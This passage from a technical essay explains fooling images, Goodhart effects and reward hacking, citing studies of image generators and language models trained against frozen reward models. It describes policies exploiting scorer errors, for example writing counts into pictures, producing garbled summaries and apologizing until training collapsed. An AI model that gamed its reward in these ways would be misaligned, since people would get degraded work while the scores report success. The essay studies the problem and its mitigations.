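| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

The networks were less confident on noise than on real images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, although 82.5% is still high. After the noise was optimized, they were more confident on it than on real images for every dataset. A network can therefore have moderate confidence on random unfamiliar inputs and very high confidence on those a search selects, so tests on random inputs are of little use for predicting what a search will find.

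### Learning labels without learning images

Nguyen and colleagues had a different leading hypothesis, which concerns what training leaves out. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image. The territory on the lion side of its boundaries may be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. An image deep inside that territory gets a confident label even if it resembles no photograph. A generative model learns the joint probability

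$$p(x, y) = p(x) \, p(y \mid x)$$

and so also has an estimate of $p(x)$, how likely the image is in the first place. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that one could discount a confident label when $p(x)$ is low, but the generative models of 2014 could not yet handle ImageNet.

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, which leaves room for the missing information. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this freedom to store an estimate of how likely the image is:

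$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for all images. Take the two cat pictures from the introduction to softmax, with logits of 5, 2 and 1 for the first and 0, −6 and −6 for the second. The network is more confident about the second, but on this reading the first picture is about 160 times as likely. In an ordinary classifier that comparison means little, because training never adjusts the overall level of the logits to match the frequency of images. Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the training objective that does.

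Testing the hypothesis then requires a model that estimates $p(x)$ well, but a trained generative model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. An image of this size has 3,072 dimensions, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

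Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the means and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets. Nobody had optimized the house numbers to score well, so a filter based on this $p(x)$ would fail even if nobody searched for inputs that fool it.

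The difference between high density and typicality in many dimensions helps explain this. With 3,072 independent Gaussian values, the density is highest where all of them are zero, and is $e^{1536}$ times higher there than at a typical sample. But samples lie about 55 units from that point and practically never come near it. A blank image at the centre would pass any test for high density. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also tried using the steepness of the density around an image as a warning sign, reasoning that an isolated peak has steep sides. This worked much better than density for their type of model, but not for models like Glow.

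Their jointly trained classifier was a partial success, since learning $p(x)$ helps in some cases but doesn't solve the problem in general. They rated each detector by the probability that it scores a CIFAR-10 image higher than an unfamiliar image, where 0.5 is guessing. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, Glow's density got 0.05, the joint model's density got 0.67, and an ordinary classifier's confidence got 0.93. When they were photographs of celebrities, the joint model's density did better than the ordinary classifier's confidence, with 0.75 against 0.62.

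Researchers also use image generators directly as classifiers. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a picture, has the generator predict that noise once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest error. This approximates picking the class with the highest $p(x \mid y)$. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared such models, and similar ones for text, with discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks where a shortcut stops working. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, the generative classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. It also did better on the other four benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 12.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative loss provides little further training signal once a shortcut fits most examples,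 whereas a generative model has to account for the whole input.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found nearly the opposite for generators repurposed to match pictures with text prompts. These generators relied heavily on the background, and their accuracy dropped far more than that of comparable vision-language models on a benchmark designed to reveal that reliance. Li and colleagues trained their models from scratch for each task, which may explain the difference.

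Even a perfect record on shortcuts would not settle the matter of fooling images, because a generative classifier usually discards $p(x)$ when it reports a label. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y) \, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y') \, p(y')}$$

Suppose that an image of static has a density of $10^{-5000}$ under the model for "lion" and $10^{-5003}$ under the model for "library", and that these are the only classes and equally common. The classifier then assigns "lion" a probability of 99.9%, even though the image is extremely unlikely under both models. Goodfellow and colleagues found a related weakness in 2014, when a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of clean digits misclassified 97.5% of adversarial ones.

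Some discriminative classifiers do learn a good deal about what objects look like. Santurkar and colleagues generated images using adversarially trained networks, which were still trained only on $p(y \mid x)$, but with perturbed images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) studies this ability to generate images by interpreting the logits as Grathwohl and colleagues do. Ordinary classifier training does nothing to lower the scores of unnatural images, as Nguyen and colleagues argued, but replacing $p(y \mid x)$ with a generative objective is neither necessary for meaningful gradients nor sufficient to prevent confident mistakes.

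### What preference data leave open

Reward models have a similar gap in their training. The Bradley-Terry loss involves only the responses that people compared. If a function $h(x, y)$ is zero for every response in the dataset, the reward $r + h$ has the same training loss as $r$, however large $h$ is elsewhere. Adding such an $h$ can make a meaningless response score higher than every good one.

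The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. A dataset of 8,000 comparisons contains at most 16,000 different responses, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. $h$ cannot be arbitrary, because the same weights score all responses, and what the network learned from the comparisons carries over to similar text, as it must for a reward model to be useful. But for text unlike anything in the dataset, the score is an extrapolation that no comparison has checked, and held-out comparisons do not check it either if their responses come from the same source.

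Kang and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that strange responses will get mediocre scores. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action in a labelling task that paid +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming any one class earns −3.5 on average. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for the labels and 0 for abstaining, so a policy that picked the action with the highest prediction abstained more often.

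That caution depended on absolute rewards in the training data, which comparisons do not supply. A reward model that gives every response the same score has the same loss whether that score is −10 or 10, so the loss does not determine whether a fallback score would be above or below the scores of ordinary answers. This follows from the formula alone, and only measurements on actual reward models can show where their scores drift. Even a low fallback score would protect only against random strange text, because policy training favors any strange text that still scores high.

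The ReLU theorem carries over less well to reward models. Tokens come from a fixed list, so a response cannot be scaled up like an image, and the attention layers of a language model are not piecewise affine. The argument about small aligned changes applies loosely. If a reward model gives an extra 0.01 points for each phrase of a certain kind, 500 such phrases would add 5 points, provided their effects add up. A difference of 5 points corresponds to a 99.3% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

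### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms for this breakdown, two of which require only selection for a high score.

In the regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, $M = G + \text{error}$, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for positive errors. If the goal and the error are independent and standard normal, the expected goal is half the proxy. A response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The high scores overstate quality, but picking the response with the highest score is still the best choice.

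In the extremal effect, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. The world may work differently there, or the proxy may be a simplified model that was accurate only where people had made observations, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to errors in interpolation and the extremal effect to errors in extrapolation.

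Fooling images are mainly a case of the extremal effect, specifically the kind caused by an inadequate model. The criteria for being a picture of a starfish are the same for odd images, but the network's approximation of them fails there. On photographs, AlexNet's confidence tended to be higher when the label was correct. If the errors on optimized images were regressional, an image classified with 99.99% confidence should be even more likely to show the object, but the images that look like static show no object.

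The two effects are harder to distinguish when errors have no typical size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing too hard is useless or harmful, and that harm is more likely when very large errors are not rare enough. In the simple regressional model, where errors are thin-tailed, a policy's true reward should keep rising during training, but more slowly than the proxy. Under the extremal effect, the two may rise together while the policy's responses resemble the reward model's training data and then separate abruptly, and comparisons collected beforehand would give little warning.

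## Image generators trained against a frozen reward model

Developers also train image generators on rewards, a setup similar to a fooling experiment, with the generator as the policy. The scorer is still a frozen vision network and the output is still a picture, but the optimizer changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. The feature visualization work that used a generator kept it frozen and changed only its input code.

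### Two ways to train on a score

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from pure noise $x_T$ and makes an image in steps, often about 50. At each step, a network with weights $\theta$, guided by the prompt $c$, removes a little noise, and the last step produces the finished image $x_0$. Fine-tuning on a reward changes $\theta$ to raise the average reward $r(x_0, c)$.

A policy gradient needs the probability of whatever the policy produced, and nobody can compute this exactly for a whole diffusion image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by treating each denoising step as one action. The next, slightly cleaner picture is a random draw from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, so its probability has a simple formula. Only the finished image earns a reward, and every step that led to it shares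 the credit:

$$\Delta\theta \propto r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

This is the update used for language models, except that it sums over denoising steps and has no baseline. The method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), needs only a number from the scorer, so even an image's file size can serve as the reward.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the scorer's gradient as well. Their method, DRaFT, applies the chain rule:

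$$\Delta\theta \propto \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}$$

The right-hand factor is the pixel gradient used in gradient ascent on an image. The other factor converts the desired change in pixels into a change in weights. The gradient exploded when it was sent back through all 50 steps, and DRaFT worked better when the gradient went through only the last few steps, or even just the last one. On a reward for attractive pictures, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

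### What happened when training ran on

Both groups trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 common animals, using the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. This predictor is a small model on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained on people's ratings from 1 to 10. DDPO turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings, which is consistent with the images people rated highest being mostly artworks. With DRaFT, the pictures first improved and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring image. Clark and colleagues randomly disabled 95% of the predictor's units during training, but the collapse still happened.

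Such cases, in which the score rises through a shortcut that the designers did not want, are called reward hacking. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe a generator's pictures, and rewarded the generator when the descriptions agreed with the prompts. When prompted for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture, as in "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Fort and Whitaker had to block the same shortcut in CLIP. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward, the similarity rose, but image quality fell after many steps.

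Both groups trained generators to make images that JPEG compresses badly. With this reward, DDPO eventually lost all recognizable content and produced high-frequency noise, while DRaFT produced strong textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. These pictures are not fooling images in the sense of the 2014 experiments, because noise really is hard to compress and the scores were correct. The DDPO result does show that training can push a generator all the way to noise if each step in that direction raises the score.

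Black and colleagues identified by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated and took their sample pictures from it, so the samples look better than those from a longer run would. According to The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data*, the generator eventually destroyed all meaningful content in every task.

### Different rewards, different faults

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards on one generator. They used Janus-Pro, which writes a picture as a sequence of tokens and so resembles a language model more closely than a diffusion model does. They trained it with each of three rewards:

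- HPS, which predicts which images people prefer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt.
- ORM, a language model that accepts images and judges whether they match the prompt.

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well. The other two rewards produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures were still oversaturated because most of the gains came from HPS.

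All four setups also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether the rewards could detect such faults by collecting 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with one faulty and one faultless image in each pair. HPS was higher for the faultless image in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the LAION aesthetic score was higher for the faulty one in 118. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. A tie gives a policy no incentive to avoid or produce a fault, so some of these faults may be damage that the rewards failed to prevent rather than ways of raising the score.

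The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra reward equal to the probability that a frozen vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68% for the best existing reward. The table shows GPT-4o's realism ratings for images generated on the WISE benchmark by versions of Janus-Pro with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

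| Reward in training | 1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | not applicable | 0.55 | not applicable |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The extra reward improved realism in every case. Its main drawback was lower aesthetic ratings, which fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small model trained on HPS. Compared with the starting models, however, training did not always reduce realism. Every reward made the small model's images more realistic, even HPS, which gave them garish colours. Only the larger model lost realism, and only with HPS or the detector alone. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that training helps overall even while it introduces new faults.

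GPT-4o is also a neural network, so its ratings can't replace human judgments. ArtifactReward is another frozen scorer, and it misjudged about one pair in five. With longer training, the generator could learn to exploit those mistakes.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It gives each image a suspicion score, which is the image's rank under the proxy reward minus its average rank under two other reward models. An image that scores higher than 95% of its batch on the proxy, but only 20% and 30% on the others, gets a suspicion score of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores.

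GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the two drift too far apart, or after a set number of steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it eventually gets from the original model. A third component gives more credit to good images that differ from the others generated for the same prompt.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxy rewards. One, GenEval, checks whether a picture has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The other measures whether requested text is legible. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference models that were not used in training.

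| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval: before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GenEval: no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| GenEval: penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.73 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |
| Text: before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| Text: no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
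| Text: penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| Text: GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| Text: GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 9.51 | 22.31 | 21.03 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of training without a penalty and avoided most, but not all, of the damage. On GenEval, both preference scores ended slightly below where they started, and on text rendering they fell between 600 and 1,400 training steps.

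Runs with the ordinary penalty got better preference scores, but they had also made less progress on the proxy, which may explain the better scores. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty mainly slows reward hacking. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults.

The penalty can also block real progress. In another test, He and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a strong penalty, 28% for one trained without a penalty, and 38% for one trained with GARDO.

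### Ceilings that differ from prompt to prompt

The highest score a good picture can reach may also depend on the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores and its upper end varied between prompts. They argue that pushing all prompts towards one target causes reward hacking. Suppose the best acceptable picture of a plain white cup scores 0.7 and the best of a dragon scores 0.9. If the target is 0.9, a good picture of a dragon can reach it, but a picture of the cup can reach it only through the scorer's mistakes.

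The loss they criticize is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ a target shared by all prompts. Because $C$ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient, so setting it too high cannot by itself do harm. The trouble is that this loss has no stopping point, and it keeps pushing the cup's score up after the acceptable pictures run out. The scorer's own maximum may lie far above that ceiling, as it did when near-blank images outscored photographs on CLIP similarity.

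Ba and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each prompt. Before training, they generate candidate images, score them with several reward models, and keep the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on another. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the scores on the front, which the generator has already reached.

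They also distinguish weak reward models from strong ones. CLIP picks the image that people prefer only 60.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for HP, the best model they tested. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Their full system monitors for early signs of collapse, drops the reward model responsible, and returns to an earlier checkpoint, so the combined reward does not stay frozen. People preferred its images nearly 80% of the time, but only 17.1% of images beat the baseline on all four reward models.

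### Distorted pictures instead of static

Pixel searches typically ended in static, abstract patterns or scattered dots. Trained generators mostly still produce recognizable pictures, but these can depart from the prompt. Other recent work describes similar faults. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports unrequested people appearing in scenes and a drift towards animation. *Explicit Critic Guidance* lists recurring styles, missing backgrounds and repeated structures, and *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes attractive pictures of people that ignore details of the prompt. In an example from *MIRA* (2025), an optimizer adjusted only the generator's starting noise to raise the aesthetic score for the prompt "a fly". The resulting image scored well but did not show a fly.

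Repetition does not require any error in the scorer, because even with a perfect reward, the average reward is highest when the generator always produces the single best-scoring image. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also holds that imperfect rewards are not the only cause of lost diversity. A collapse to one image is therefore weaker evidence of a fooled scorer than an extra limb that earns a higher score.

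The closest comparison with fooling images comes from Clark and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion so that a frozen ResNet-50 would label its pictures "cat" when the prompt was "bear", "dog" or "mouse". The reward was the logarithm of the confidence in "cat". One-pixel searches against a ResNet-50 had produced coloured dots on a black canvas, but the generator produced animals that mostly kept their shape and gained a cat-like texture. This result rests on a few sample pictures rather than a measured success rate. Still, the scorer and goal were much the same, and changing what the optimizer could adjust was enough to produce animals instead of dots.

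The reward models have not necessarily become harder to fool. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of OpenCLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, and OpenCLIP is one of the encoders that dotted canvases fooled. Similar canvases that fool these reward models probably exist, but generators seldom produce them.

The generator's starting distribution offers an explanation. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy makes image $a$ more likely than image $b$ only if

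$$r(a) - r(b) > \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, if the starting model makes an oversaturated picture $e^5$ times less likely than a normal one, the oversaturated picture needs a reward only 0.05 points higher to become as likely as the normal one, and anything above that makes it more likely. If static is $e^{1000}$ times less likely than a normal picture, it needs a reward 10 points higher.

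The main experiments of 2023 used no KL penalty, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) classes both policy gradients and direct backpropagation as methods that do not hold a generator to its original distribution. But the starting model still affects what the optimizer can discover, because DDPO learns only from images that the generator produces, 256 per round in these experiments. Drawings and bright colours appear from the start, so training can reinforce them immediately. If static almost never appears, its reward has no influence on training, however high it would be. Training can fail to find good images for the same reason. The starting model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues attribute its later progress to learning carried over from other prompts.

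The architecture further restricts which images training can find. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed representation of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder expands into the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image. Both groups left the decoder frozen, so training could not set individual pixels freely. These limits make noise unlikely but still possible. The JPEG reward led to noise because more texture always raised the score, whereas a learned reward may not rise steadily as ordinary pictures turn into static.

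### Does backpropagation bring back the noise?

Plain gradient ascent on pixels produces high-frequency noise, so DRaFT and similar methods would probably push a generator toward it too. Policy gradient methods are less likely to find a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, because they have to use a limited sample of images to estimate which changes raise the reward.

Some results fit this expectation. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) tested ReFL, which also backpropagates through the reward model. ReFL quickly raised scores from the preference model ImageReward, but the pictures became overly detailed and full of high-frequency noise. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) found drastic artifacts after direct fine-tuning on a reward. This fine-tuning lowered a four-step generator's GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.62, whereas training a network to choose better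 starting noise raised it to 0.77. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces reward hacking by smoothing the frozen reward model's gradients, which suggests that irregular gradients are part of the problem.

Other results do not fit. He et al. report that policy-gradient training without a KL penalty produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. DDPO and DRaFT used the same base generator and the same animals for the aesthetic reward, and the reported failures there were drawings and near-identical pictures, not noise.

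Differences in speed make the comparison harder. A method that raises the reward 200 times faster will have optimized much further by the time anyone examines its images. A fair test would train copies of the same generator with each method until they reached the same reward, then measure the high-frequency power in their images. None of these experiments did this, so it remains plausible but unproven that backpropagation itself causes more noise.

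Language models usually learn from policy gradients, partly because choosing discrete tokens stops a gradient from passing directly from the reward to the weights. If backpropagation does turn out to produce noisier images, DDPO's failures are the better guide to how language models fail, because DDPO also uses policy gradients. Its failures were more often drawings and misspelled labels than static.

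## Language models and the reward models that score them

Language models, like image generators, can be trained past the point where a higher score means better work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports this in policies that summarized Reddit posts. The reward model had learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries, and training against it worked well at first. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

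"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used a KL penalty to limit overoptimization and to keep the policy from settling on one kind of output. To test how optimization affected summary quality, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually summaries with higher predicted rewards tended to be worse.

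One heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, summarized a complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and continued in that style. Its summaries of other posts reuse the same phrases and misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as long and low-quality but true to the rough gist of the post. They therefore resemble the garish but recognizable pictures from overtrained image generators more than they resemble static.

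### A law for the rise and fall

Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human judgments than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. In each of 100,000 comparisons between two responses, they recorded the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion weights against a frozen proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which they did not use to train it.

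They measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

The square root makes $d$ behave like an ordinary distance. If a bell curve shifts sideways by $\delta$ standard deviations, the KL divergence between the new and old curves is $\delta^2/2$. Doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but only doubles $d$.

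For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the gold reward at $d = 1$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gains diminish as $d$ increases. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero, so $R(d)$ is the improvement from training.

The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the slope reaches zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 2.33$, so the gold reward peaks near $d = 10.3$. The reward returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 3.33$, near $d = 28$.

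| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

At $d = 28$ the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. Under this law, the policy always loses all its gains at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak out to $d = 20$ and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0. The peak is not visible in the proxy reward, which in the experiments kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

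Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner than one with 1.2 billion, since the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

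Nearly all of these runs used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward at any given distance stayed the same, and the policy stopped moving sooner. The penalty was thus equivalent to ending training early. Similarly, in image generators it mainly slowed reward hacking. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold reward follows a parabola, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of that divergence. They proposed this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain,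 but the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimized.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, because the regressional effect with normally distributed noise would only have slowed the rise. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

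The design makes it practical to measure the whole curve, but the gold score comes from a model rather than from human judges. The gold model and the proxies belong to the same family of language models and may share errors, and any shared error counts as quality in the experiment. A policy's real quality could therefore peak earlier than its gold reward. Gao and colleagues also leave out the errors that people make when they compare responses.

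### Later tests of the law

The law also describes training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a policy directly to fit a fixed set of comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward, and the law fitted these with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the results but did not stop the overoptimization. A fixed set of comparisons is apparently enough to produce the rise and fall, even without a frozen network to score the responses.

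Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons. A policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then improve on the starting policy by no more than

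$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the cost of shifting a bell curve turned around: a divergence of $K$ pays for a shift of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The second limit comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the useful data, moving further from the starting policy cannot help and may do harm.

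Adding comparison data therefore improves robustness very slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

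These tests selected or reweighted responses from pools of 8,192 rather than training a policy. A pool of that size limits the KL divergence to about 9. Stiennon and colleagues' strange summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, so the formula remains untested at the divergences where reinforcement learning goes badly wrong.

Changing the reward model can also change the shape of the curve, at least within one run. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) averaged each reward over several wordings of the scoring instruction and several random dropout masks on the reward model's final layer. With a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell under an ordinary reward model, but rose throughout under the averaged one. However, the policy trained with the averaged reward also stayed much closer to its starting model, so it may not have moved far enough from it to reach a peak.

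### Weddings and apologies

Overtrained policies often produce readable text. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. The policy learned to steer text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to favour responses containing apologies. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. Its internal activations differed clearly between these responses and normal ones, which might help developers detect the problem. However, the comparison shown used only eight responses of each kind.

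The policy that wrote apologies exploited an error in its reward model, but the one that wrote about weddings may not have. Wedding parties are cheerful, so the sentiment score could have been correct but too narrow a goal, much as noise really is hard to compress. As with image generators, repetition is weak evidence of an error. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such collapse to maximizing average reward, which would explain why it persists after careful tuning.

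A policy can lose variety even without a learned reward model to fool, partly because of the update rule. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on rewards that a program checks by rule. Reinforcing successful responses concentrated probability on them and led to collapse, while penalizing failures spread the freed probability over all the alternatives and preserved variety.

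### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves on average, which still lets it do something extreme on rare occasions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this loophole defeats the penalty. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error $X$, and the answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

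$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

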